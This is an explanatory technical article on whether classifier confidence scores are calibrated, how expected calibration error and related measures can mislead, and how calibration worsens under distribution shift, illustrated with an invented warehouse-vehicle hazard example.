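# Calibration of Model Confidence under Distribution Shift as a Safety Assumption

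## What is a calibrated confidence score, and why would a hazard analysis rely on one?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers also give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that the output is right. This reading is correct if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 80% of a calibrated model's outputs with confidence 0.8 are right.

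Before a machine goes into service, safety engineers estimate how often it could hurt someone, and for that they need a probability of failure for each part. Failure records can supply one for a relay or a valve. A neural network usually has no such records, but it produces a confidence score with every output. The score looks like a probability, so engineers have a practical reason to want to treat it as one.

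The following example and its numbers are invented. A warehouse vehicle passes 20 crossings an hour, and a person is present at 1% of them. A camera model classifies each crossing as "clear" or "person". The vehicle keeps its speed when the model outputs "clear" with confidence of at least 0.99 (the acceptance threshold) and otherwise slows down. On test data, the vehicle accepts 90% of crossings as clear, and the model's mean confidence on those crossings is 0.998. The dangerous event is a false clear, which is an accepted "clear" output when a person is present. A separate laser scanner should then stop the vehicle, but it fails on 1 demand in 100.

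### From raw outputs to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The model outputs the class with the largest result, and that result is the confidence score. Suppose the camera model computes logits of 5.2 for "clear" and −1.0 for "person". Then exp(5.2) is about 181.3, exp(−1.0) is about 0.37, and the confidence in "clear" is 181.3 / 181.6, or 0.998.

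With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99, so the vehicle keeps its speed whenever the logit for "clear" is higher by at least that much. Multiplying both logits by 1.5 leaves the output as "clear" but raises a confidence of 0.998 to 0.9999. The network learns the scale of its logits in training, because nothing in the softmax formula fixes the right one.

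There is some reason to hope that training will produce calibrated scores. The usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a network for giving low probability to the correct label, and its expected value is lowest only when the network outputs the true probabilities. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and that overfitting can undermine it in practice.

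*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) also argues that softmax values cannot be read as probabilities of being correct, because softmax assumes a closed world with a fixed set of classes. The camera model must divide its total of 1 between "clear" and "person" even when a fallen pallet blocks the crossing.

### The formal definition

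The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Y for the correct label, Ŷ for the model's output and P̂ for its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the cases where the score is p, the output is correct with probability p. Guo and colleagues take this probability over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Calibration therefore depends on the population of cases, and a model that is calibrated in one warehouse can be miscalibrated in the next.

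The definition also concerns groups of outputs. As *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) stresses, knowing that 70% of the predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30% that will fail. The definition above also covers only the class that the model chose. Minderer and colleagues call this condition top-label calibration and describe it as slightly weaker than calibration for every class. It pools the vehicle's "clear" outputs at 0.99 with its "person" outputs at 0.99, so the model could be overconfident about "clear" (more often wrong than the score implies) and underconfident about "person" while the average accuracy still matched the score.

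Even when calibration holds for the accepted "clear" outputs, the vehicle can have a high mean confidence and still miss many of the people present. Out of 1,000 crossings, 10 have a person present. The vehicle accepts a "clear" output at 900 crossings, with a mean confidence of 0.998. A calibrated model is wrong on 0.2% of those, or 1.8 crossings. Unless the scanner stopped it, the vehicle would therefore keep its speed at nearly a fifth of the crossings where a person is present. The mean confidence is high mainly because most crossings are empty.

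### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Ranking is the ability to give right outputs higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are; engineers usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right output outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. A model can have any one of accuracy, ranking and calibration without the other two:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Ranks right above wrong? |
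|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, confidence always 0.60 | 95% | No, 35 points too low | No |
| Always names the same one of three equally common classes, confidence always 1/3 | 33% | Yes | No |
| Right 40% of the time, confidence 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong | 40% | No | Yes, perfectly |

The model in the last row is a hypothetical share-price forecaster from *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023). An investor who ignores every forecast with confidence 0.4 never makes a bad trade. The paper compares it with a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. That second model is perfectly calibrated, but because its score never changes, the investor can't use it to avoid the 5% of forecasts that are wrong.

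Suppose the warehouse camera model outputs "clear" with confidence 0.99 at every crossing, without using the image. If 99% of crossings are clear, the model is 99% accurate and perfectly calibrated. It also meets the acceptance threshold every time, yet it misses every person. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes more generally that a model that always returns the overall class frequencies is calibrated but uninformative. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) concludes that calibration and the ability to separate cases are fully independent, so an evaluation has to measure both.

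Ranking and calibration also vary independently in trained networks, so a good result on one is poor evidence for the other. Galil and colleagues evaluated 523 image classifiers and found that in one family of networks (DLA) the larger models were better at ranking but worse calibrated, while in another (XCiT) the reverse was true.

### The finding of overconfidence

Calibration became a prominent concern in deep learning after 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared older and newer networks. They tested LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Across most of their datasets and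 models, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

Guo and colleagues explain this by the scale of the logits. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still improve on the training objective by scaling up its logits, which raises its confidence. They found that calibration worsened with greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but they did not claim to have shown causes.

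The finding does not hold for every later network. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that several newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that still newer image models were underconfident on data like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. An analyst who assumes that a network is overconfident may therefore be wrong about the direction of the error. The direction matters because underconfidence makes the vehicle slow down unnecessarily, while overconfidence can send it at full speed towards a person.

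### Hazard analysis and the safety case

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes hazard analysis as identifying hazards, then looking for their causes and estimating the risk, usually from the likelihood of the hazard and the severity of the harm. One common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses prompt words to find ways a design can depart from its intended behaviour. A perception system can cause a hazard by misrepresenting the surroundings. Even if a vehicle's decision rule works perfectly, the vehicle can still hit a person its camera model has missed.

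The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. That use includes an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The word "confidence" has a second meaning in this literature. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses it for the probability that a claim in the argument is true, given the evidence. This differs from a model's confidence score, although a claim may depend on that score.

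Molloy and McDermid give the example of a model that is "93% certain" that an object is a pedestrian. They warn that such measures are often not statistically robust, but they also hold that an analyst must assign some uncertainty to a learned model with a safety-critical function. The model's confidence score is the obvious candidate for that estimate, though whether it is adequate depends on how it is used.

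### What each use of the score assumes

With an **acceptance threshold**, the system acts on outputs whose confidence is above the threshold and does something cautious with the rest. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a component that compares the uncertainty of an estimate with a fixed limit and substitutes a safe default, such as the worst-case value, when the uncertainty exceeds the limit. For the vehicle, the default is to slow down.

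Accepting only outputs above a confidence threshold works well if the score tends to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Galil and colleagues compare two image classifiers. The one with better overall accuracy never reaches 95% accuracy on its accepted outputs at any threshold, while the other exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images. The score need not be a probability if engineers choose the threshold by measuring the error rate among accepted outputs on labelled data, and if that rate stays the same in operation. An engineer who picks a threshold of 0.99 in order to get at most 1% errors makes the much stronger assumption that the model is calibrated above that threshold.

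Guo and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic system should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. If a clinic refers the lowest-scoring tenth of its scans each day, the scores only have to rank the scans correctly. If it refers every scan below a fixed score, the scores must also stay at the same level, because if they all drift upwards, fewer scans reach the doctor even though the order is unchanged. And if the doctor treats 0.6 as a 60% chance that the diagnosis is correct, the scores must also be calibrated.

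**Weight in sensor fusion.** A system with several sensors can average their readings, weighting each by its confidence. *Horus* (2020) tests this as one of three methods for steering a vehicle. Suppose one sensor indicates a turn of 10 degrees with confidence 0.9 and another indicates 0 degrees with confidence 0.6. The weighted average is 6 degrees. If the first sensor's confidence should have been 0.6, the average should be 5 degrees. An error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor cancels out, so the weights need not be true probabilities. But they must be comparable across sensors. If 0.9 from a camera and 0.9 from a radar stand for different reliabilities, the weighting will be wrong even if each sensor's scores rank its own readings correctly.

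A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. In this case, the vehicle reaches a person at full speed if the camera model produces a false clear and the scanner fails. An analyst could subtract the model's mean confidence from 1 to get a false-clear probability of 0.002, then multiply it by the scanner's failure probability of 0.01. This use requires the most accurate score, because any error in the 0.002 changes the result proportionally. The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, but dust in the air could blind both sensors.

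Analysts traditionally avoid putting a model's score in a fault tree. They normally fix the tree's probabilities at design time, as Groß and colleagues note. For example, *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) builds its tree from a learned component's false negative rate, which is measured over many inputs, and the chance that a second detector fails to override the component. For estimates made during operation, Groß and colleagues require more than a bare score can provide. They define certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct, justified at a stated level of statistical confidence.

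### Three ways the data can change

All of these uses apply an error rate, a scale or a probability from test data to operation. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in operation. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the main kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y changes.

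Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In the warehouse, failing lamps could make dim images more common.

In label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. If the warehouse hires more staff, people may be present at 2% of crossings instead of 1%, but they look the same on camera.

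In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. Suppose the site decides that a worker standing just outside the painted lines counts as a person at the crossing. The correct label for an image of that worker changes from "clear" to "person", even though every pixel is the same.

The taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a residual category for real changes that do not fit a single kind of shift. Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors, the seasons and changes in fashion among the sources of shift over time, and add that a different camera or different image processing can create a mismatch before the system starts driving.

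## How is calibration measured, and what does expected calibration error miss?

To find out whether a change in the data has damaged calibration, engineers first need a way to measure it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions on a labelled test set into bins by confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = (n_1/N) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/N) × |acc_M − conf_M|

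Here N is the number of predictions and M is the number of bins. For bin m, n_m is the number of predictions in it, conf_m is their mean confidence, and acc_m is the share that are right. Bins are necessary because calibration is defined in terms of accuracy at each exact score, and a network rarely produces the same score twice. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that a finite test set can therefore never measure calibration exactly.

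Suppose a model with two classes makes 1,000 predictions. Its confidence is never below 0.5, so bins of width 0.1 give five groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.0060 |
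| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.0160 |

The last bin contributes 800/1,000 × |0.96 − 0.98| = 0.016. The five contributions add up to an ECE of 0.0275, or 2.75%. The last bin has the smallest gap but accounts for more than half of the ECE because it holds most of the predictions.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. Here the point for the lowest bin lies just above the diagonal, which means underconfidence, and the other four lie below it, which means overconfidence. ECE takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a bin is underconfident or overconfident. However, the diagram gives a bin of 20 predictions the same prominence as a bin of 800.

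### Errors that cancel within a bin

ECE compares only mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might make 1,000 predictions that all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Half have confidence 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and half have confidence 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. Mean confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 95%, so ECE is zero, although every score is off by 0.08. An engineer who sets the acceptance threshold at 0.99 expects 1% errors among the accepted outputs and gets 9%.

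Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, constructed a more extreme case in which 450 predictions with confidence 0.52 are all wrong and 550 with confidence 0.58 are all right. The confidence scores differ from the actual accuracies by 0.465 on average, but ECE with ten bins is 0.003.

No choice of bins guarantees that the binned error is close to the true calibration error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this for a model whose score varies continuously and is different for every input. For any set of bins, there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is zero while the true calibration error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their construction, the model's scores are too high for half of the inputs in each bin and too low for the other half, so the errors cancel. They also prove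 that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error.

That construction is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They recalibrated VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, by using labelled data to adjust its scores to match observed accuracy. They then measured its calibration error on 25,000 other images. With 15 bins, the usual number, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. These figures use a root-mean-square version of the error, and the pattern was the same with ECE.

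### The choice of bins

In the example with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, switching from 10 bins to 15 would put a boundary at 0.933, between the two groups. ECE would rise from 0 to 0.08 with no change in the model.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case. An event never happens for half of the inputs and always happens for the other half. The model gives the event a probability of 0.499 for the first half and 0.501 for the second. With an odd number of equally wide bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the measured error is almost exactly zero, but with an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is 0.499.

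The choice of calibration metric also affects which recalibration method appears best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight methods to one network and ranked the results with 32 variants of the calibration error. By standard ECE, the best method was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on labelled data. When they gave each bin the same number of predictions and computed the error separately for each class, temperature scaling came seventh. Rankings were steadier with equal-count bins. As the number of bins varied between 10 and 50, the mean correlation between rankings was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins.

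### Sampling noise

Finer bins reduce cancellation but contain fewer predictions each, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 in one bin, 90 of them are right on average, but the number varies between test sets with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The observed accuracy therefore differs from 0.9 by about 0.024 on average, although the true gap is zero. These chance gaps do not cancel across bins because ECE adds up their absolute values.

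Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated scores with the same distribution as those of real networks and set the true accuracy at each score, so they knew the true error. On samples of 200 predictions, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large for perfectly calibrated models. Since cancellation lowers the measured value and sampling noise raises it, ECE can be too low or too high.

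In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes over 10,000 labelled cases. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. A safety engineer with 500 labelled crossings therefore can't conclude from a low ECE that the scores are accurate to within a few points.

One correction, from meteorology, takes the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and subtracts the amount expected by chance, a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the observed accuracy in the bin and n is the number of predictions. Suppose 87 of the 100 predictions at 0.9 are right. The squared gap is 0.0009 and the correction is 0.87 × 0.13 / 99, or about 0.0011. The result is slightly below zero, so this bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test cases needed grows with the square root of the number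 of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, which divides predictions into bins of equal size and increases the number of bins while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. For seven of ten networks, it selected the same recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error, compared with three of ten for standard ECE. But it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. In the example with 0.91 and 0.99, accuracy falls from the first bin to the second when there are two bins, so the method would use a single bin and report an error of zero.

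### Small groups and rare dangers

ECE weights each bin by its size, so a serious error in a small bin hardly affects it. Suppose 9,900 predictions lie in lower bins with a gap of 0.001, and 100 predictions at 0.99 have an accuracy of only 0.80. Then

ECE = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0029

This looks excellent. But a system with an acceptance threshold of 0.99 acts on exactly those 100 outputs, and 20 of them are wrong.

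The maximum calibration error takes the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, which is 0.19 in this case. It is noisy because even the smallest bin can determine the result. For example, three predictions at 0.9 confidence, one of them wrong, produce a gap of 0.23. Overconfident and underconfident predictions within a bin can also still cancel out, because the measure uses the same bin averages as ECE.

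The warehouse vehicle's problem is instead that errors are rare among its accepted "clear" outputs, which make up 90% of the total and so dominate ECE. If 1,000 crossings produce 3.6 false clears instead of the 1.8 that the scores imply, the dangerous event is twice as frequent as expected, but the gap among clear outputs is only 0.002 and adds 0.0018 to ECE. Nixon and colleagues similarly note that for rare events such as accidents, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 is hard to establish and may matter much more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301.

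ECE also ignores how harmful each error is. Reporting a clear path when a person is there counts the same as reporting a person who isn't there, although the second error only slows the vehicle down. ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so a model with a confidence of 0.90 gets the same score whether it is right 86% or 94% of the time.

### The restriction to the top class

Standard ECE tests only the probability that the model assigns to the class it chose. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. ECE tests only the 50%, although the doctor may care most about the 10%.

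Classwise error, which Kumar and colleagues call marginal calibration error, tests the probability of each class separately and then averages over the classes. For a camera model with only two classes, "clear" and "person", the main benefit is that it separates the two. Suppose the model gives 500 "clear" outputs at 0.95 that are right 92% of the time, and 500 "person" outputs at 0.95 that are right 98% of the time. Together, these outputs are 95% accurate, so the ECE is zero. The classwise error is 0.03, and checking the "clear" outputs separately shows that the model is overconfident in them, which is the dangerous direction.

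Nixon and colleagues found that ECE on ImageNet depends heavily on whether predictions are pooled across classes. Histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each score with the average accuracy in its bin, reduced standard ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed ECE separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. The method had corrected the average over all classes but left most of the error in the individual classes.

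### The Brier score

The constant model that outputs "clear" with confidence 0.99 at every crossing has an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalises such a model, because it also reflects how well the scores separate the cases. It averages the squared difference between the model's probability f and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

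Lower scores are better. The constant model scores 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, while a model that always assigned probability 1 to the correct outcome would score 0.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a separation term. Write q for the actual frequency of the event among cases with score f. Then

Brier score = average of (f − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The calibration term, (f − q)², is the squared calibration error. The separation term, q(1 − q), is small when the scores sort the cases into groups where the event almost always or almost never happens. For the constant model, the calibration term is 0, so the whole 0.0099 comes from poor separation. In the example with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, where the event is "the output is right", the calibration term is 0.08² = 0.0064 and the separation term is 0.0459, which gives 0.0523. Calibration errors can't cancel in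 the Brier score because it needs no bins. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites this advantage and adds that the Brier score covers all classes and is a proper score, meaning that a model gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities.

However, the total does not show how much of it is miscalibration, and separating the two terms requires estimating q, which usually means using bins again. A forecaster can even have a better Brier score than another but worse calibration. The share-price forecaster with confidence 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong scores 0.16. A forecaster that is right equally often, 40% of the time, and always reports 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. The Brier score is also nearly as insensitive to rare dangers as ECE. Doubling the vehicle's false clears from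 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 crossings raises the score by only about 0.0018.

### Discontinuity and smoothed measures

Even with unlimited data and no bins, ECE has another flaw, which is that a tiny change in a model's scores can change it greatly. In the earlier example of an event that happens for exactly half of the inputs, a model that always gives the event a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gives 0.499 where the event never happens and 0.501 where it always does, each score changes by only 0.001, but the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Błasiok and colleagues expect ECE to greatly overstate how far neural networks are from being calibrated for a similar reason, because a network is likely to give every input a slightly different score.

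They propose to measure that distance directly. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001. It is hard to compute, because it depends on the inputs as well as on the scores and labels, but the smooth calibration error approximates it. This is the largest possible value of

average of (y − f) × w(f)

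where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than the score does. Scores that are close together must therefore have nearly the same weight, and their errors offset each other. In the example, the two scores are 0.002 apart, so their weights can differ by at most 0.002, and the smooth calibration error is 0.0005. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), this is essentially the best approximation that scores and labels alone allow.

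Błasiok and colleagues also advise people who want to keep using bins to shift all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting calibration error. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

Smoothing has a serious drawback for a system with an acceptance threshold, because a tiny change in a score can reverse the decision. Suppose the camera model outputs "clear" with confidence 0.989 at every empty crossing and 0.991 at every crossing with a person. Changing each score by 0.001 would make them all 0.99, which is calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But with a threshold of 0.99, the vehicle slows down at every empty crossing and keeps its speed at every crossing with a person. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use a similar example,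 with a threshold of 0.75, to show that a small distance from calibration guarantees nothing about decisions.

### Measures built for decisions

Rossellini and colleagues say that a calibration measure should be testable, meaning that it can be estimated from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable.

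The exact ECE, by contrast, limits the avoidable loss when a decision-maker applies a threshold to the score: reinterpreting the scores could reduce the expected loss by at most the ECE. But Rossellini and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every data distribution unless the model's scores mostly take a limited number of distinct values, which softmax scores don't.

The guarantee is also too loose for rare hazards. A threshold of 0.99 is the right choice if a false clear carries a loss of 0.99 and an unnecessary slowdown a loss of 0.01. People are present at 1% of crossings, so a vehicle that ignored its camera and never slowed down would lose an average of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 per crossing. That is already below 0.01, the upper limit on avoidable loss that an ECE of 0.01 guarantees.

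Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error, which considers every possible interval of scores and takes the largest value of

|average of (y − f), counting cases outside the interval as zero|

One of these intervals runs from the acceptance threshold up to 1. In the example with 0.91 and 0.99, the interval from 0.95 to 1 contains half the predictions, and the gap there is 0.08. The cutoff error is therefore 0.04, whereas ECE with ten bins was zero.

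The cutoff error is testable, and it limits the loss compared with any reinterpretation that keeps the scores in the same order. Dividing it by the share of outputs that the system accepts gives a limit on the average gap among those outputs. The vehicle accepts 90% of outputs, so a cutoff error of 0.01 allows an average gap of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and the accepted error rate could be 1.3% instead of 0.2%. Under the proven sampling bound, estimating the cutoff error to within 0.01 of its true value with 95% probability requires about 5 million labelled cases. This bound is a worst-case guarantee for all intervals at once, and the typical estimation error is likely to be much smaller.

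Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that a small cutoff error guarantees only that no order-preserving correction of the scores would help much. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds the scores to a grid and estimates the most any decision-maker could have gained by changing actions in hindsight. It chooses the grid so that the rounding error and the measured loss are about equal. Up to a logarithmic factor, its estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, like that of the cutoff error. The error of binned ECE shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. In experiments where the best correction changed the order of the scores, the new measure still tracked the avoidable loss, but the cutoff error did not.

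Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues reply that the restriction leaves out systematic overconfidence and underconfidence. This objection seems too strong, since pulling every score towards 0.5 corrects overconfidence without changing the order of the scores. The disagreement matters less for the vehicle, which has one threshold and two actions. If outputs at 0.99 were less reliable than outputs at 0.91, a safety engineer would investigate the model and would be unlikely to program the vehicle to trust only the lower score.

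### ECE as a quick comparison

Despite these flaws, ECE remains the most popular measure, as Roschewitz and colleagues note. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) uses ECE because it is common in the literature and relatively easy to interpret, but acknowledges that the result depends on the bins. ECE also takes little computation, and a single number makes it practical to compare many models. For example, *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (Tomani and Buettner, 2020) uses it to compare training methods across 29 kinds of altered data.

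For that purpose, ECE is often good enough. Guo and colleagues found a gap of more than 11 points between ResNet and LeNet, which is hard to explain by sampling noise on a test set of 10,000 images. A difference between 2% and 3% would be much weaker evidence, because finer bins at least doubled the calibration error measured for VGG16. A fair comparison uses the same test set and the same bins for every model, preferably bins of equal count with a correction for noise, and also reports the Brier score. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the exact ECE is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, so a model with a small exact ECE is close to calibrated.

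### A safety question about one threshold

The vehicle's engineers have a narrower question: how often is a "clear" output wrong when its confidence is at least 0.99? The threshold already fixes the interval, so they don't need bins or a search over intervals. They can collect the accepted "clear" outputs on labelled test data and count the false clears. The table compares this accepted error rate with the other measures:

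| Case | ECE, ten bins | Largest gap in a bin | Cutoff error | Errors among outputs at 0.99 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 is right 99% of the time, 0.99 is right 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 9,900 predictions with a gap of 0.001, 100 at 0.99 with a gap of 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.002–0.003 | 20% |
| "Clear" at 0.99 at every crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| "Clear" at 0.989 if empty, 0.991 if a person is present | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 100% |

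The constant model has an accepted error rate of only 1%, so the engineers also need to measure the share of people it misses, which here is 100%. Both rates come from counts, so each needs a confidence bound that reflects the size of the test set. The rates describe only the conditions in which the engineers collected the test data.

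## How much does calibration worsen when the data change?

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of confidence scores under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, at five levels of intensity, which produced 80 altered versions of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same, so the experiment tested covariate shift.

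The comparison covered the plain softmax score and several methods meant to improve it. Temperature scaling used a constant fitted on unaltered images. The ensemble averaged the outputs of 10 networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout averaged many runs of one network, with a random subset of its units switched off in each run.

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the alterations grew stronger, whatever the method. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the altered test sets:

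| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, plain softmax | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
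| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. An engineer who compared the two only on mildly altered images could therefore choose temperature scaling and get worse calibration later. Size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong alterations.

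Good results on clean data were misleading in other tests too. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of one value, had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or displaced. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input features with random values. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% for the plain score to 11.3%. The ensemble, at 10.0%, was no better than the plain score either.

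They also tested classifiers on inputs from outside the known classes. A network trained to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences was right about 80% of the time on those classes. When they mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were right, even with the best method.

### Newer architectures

Two years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Classification error and calibration error still generally grew as the alterations got stronger, but calibration worsened more slowly in two newer designs, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets are built. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones from the same family on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated on strongly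 altered images.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether calibration on clean data predicts calibration under shift because they compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared methods of producing scores for a given network, and found that calibration on clean data usually did not predict calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues compared networks, and found that the best-calibrated architectures on clean images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. A clean test set is therefore some help in choosing an architecture but a poor guide to choosing a recalibration method.

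Minderer and colleagues argue that for the newer designs, losing accuracy under shift probably matters more in practice than losing calibration. To show that accuracy matters more in general, they compare two networks that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One network had a classification error 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases.

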